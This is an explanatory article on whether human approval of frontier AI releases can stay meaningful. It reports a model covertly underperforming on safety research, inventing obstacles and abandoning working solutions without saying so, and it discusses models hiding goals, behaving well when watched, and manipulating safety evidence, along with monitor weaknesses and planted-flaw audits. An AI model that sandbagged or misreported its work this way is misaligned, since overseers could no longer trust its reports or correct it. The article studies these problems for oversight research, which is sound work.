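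Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled way to measure the risk. She says outside investigators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their conclusions and see which evaluators are competent. The heavy redactions in November therefore weaken the part of outside review that she considers most valuable, even though METR was free to publish its verdict.

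### When AI helps to build its successor

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the figure among actions he thought clashed with its talk of safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that it reflected ordinary business and predated the company's call to slow AI development.

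A model that runs experiments and writes up the results also helps prepare the evidence people will use to approve its successor. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate research, developers should carefully consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their safety.

OpenAI found a milder form of the problem in a model it was already using. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 percent in the capability tasks. Its output did not mention that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. *Covert underperformance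 on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, adds that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work.

The model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. The experiment also doesn't show that the model spoiled the safety tests for any release. But if a model put too little effort into searching for dangerous behaviour, the approvers would receive a report of few problems and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

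### Measuring detection without recognizing the flaw

The experiment also shows that people can sometimes measure a problem they can't see in any single case. Comparing the two sets of tasks revealed the difference, so nobody had to recognize a particular piece of work as deliberately poor. A seeded test has the same advantage, because whoever plants the flaw knows it is there, however well it is hidden.

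In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true detection rate between about 20 and 99 percent, but researchers can repeat such a test far more often than a company can launch a model. If reviewers found all of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate for flaws of that kind would very probably be at least 86 percent. If they found all of 300, it would very probably be at least 99 percent.

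The harder problem is whether real flaws resemble planted ones. Let p be the share of unacceptable models whose flaws are of a kind that people know how to plant, and m the detection rate measured for those. Nothing is known about the rate for the others, so the overall detection rate s can be anywhere in the range

pm ≤ s ≤ pm + (1 − p)

If m is 90 percent and p is 70 percent, reviewers catch between 63 and 93 percent of unacceptable models. If p is only 30 percent, the range is 27 to 97 percent. Planting more flaws makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't help estimate p. A model that can recognize a test might also behave well whenever researchers are watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may do this more than the company believes.

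People who expect human approval to remain informative can also point to help from AI. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, more than any human team could have read. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between safety work and other work, so a company might use an older, better understood model to check a newer one. Outside review can help even before the reviewers begin, as it did when Anthropic's staff found the missed transcripts.

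Those who expect approval to become a formality doubt that these methods will keep up. An older model may be too weak to understand what a newer one has done, and a closely related model may share the newer one's blind spots. The August Risk Report contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review might catch mistakes that people missed, but it isn't an independent opinion on Claude. Cotra notes that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught models to do well on them.

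Time pressure could have the same effect as weak evidence. The August report is 186 pages long, and at 400 words a page, an average adult would need more than five hours to read it once, without checking anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's preparedness lead, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be true of tests a machine can run and score, but executives still have to decide whether the results justify a release.

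The optimists have the better case on accidental flaws, because people can imitate such flaws, plant them and count how many reviewers catch. But a high score on planted flaws may be weak evidence that reviewers would catch a model that conceals its aims, so the sceptics are more persuasive there. Outside reviewers would also have more influence if they reported before the decision. Under Anthropic's current policy, a required external review begins around the time the board and the trust receive a report that the chief executive has usually already approved. The company says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.
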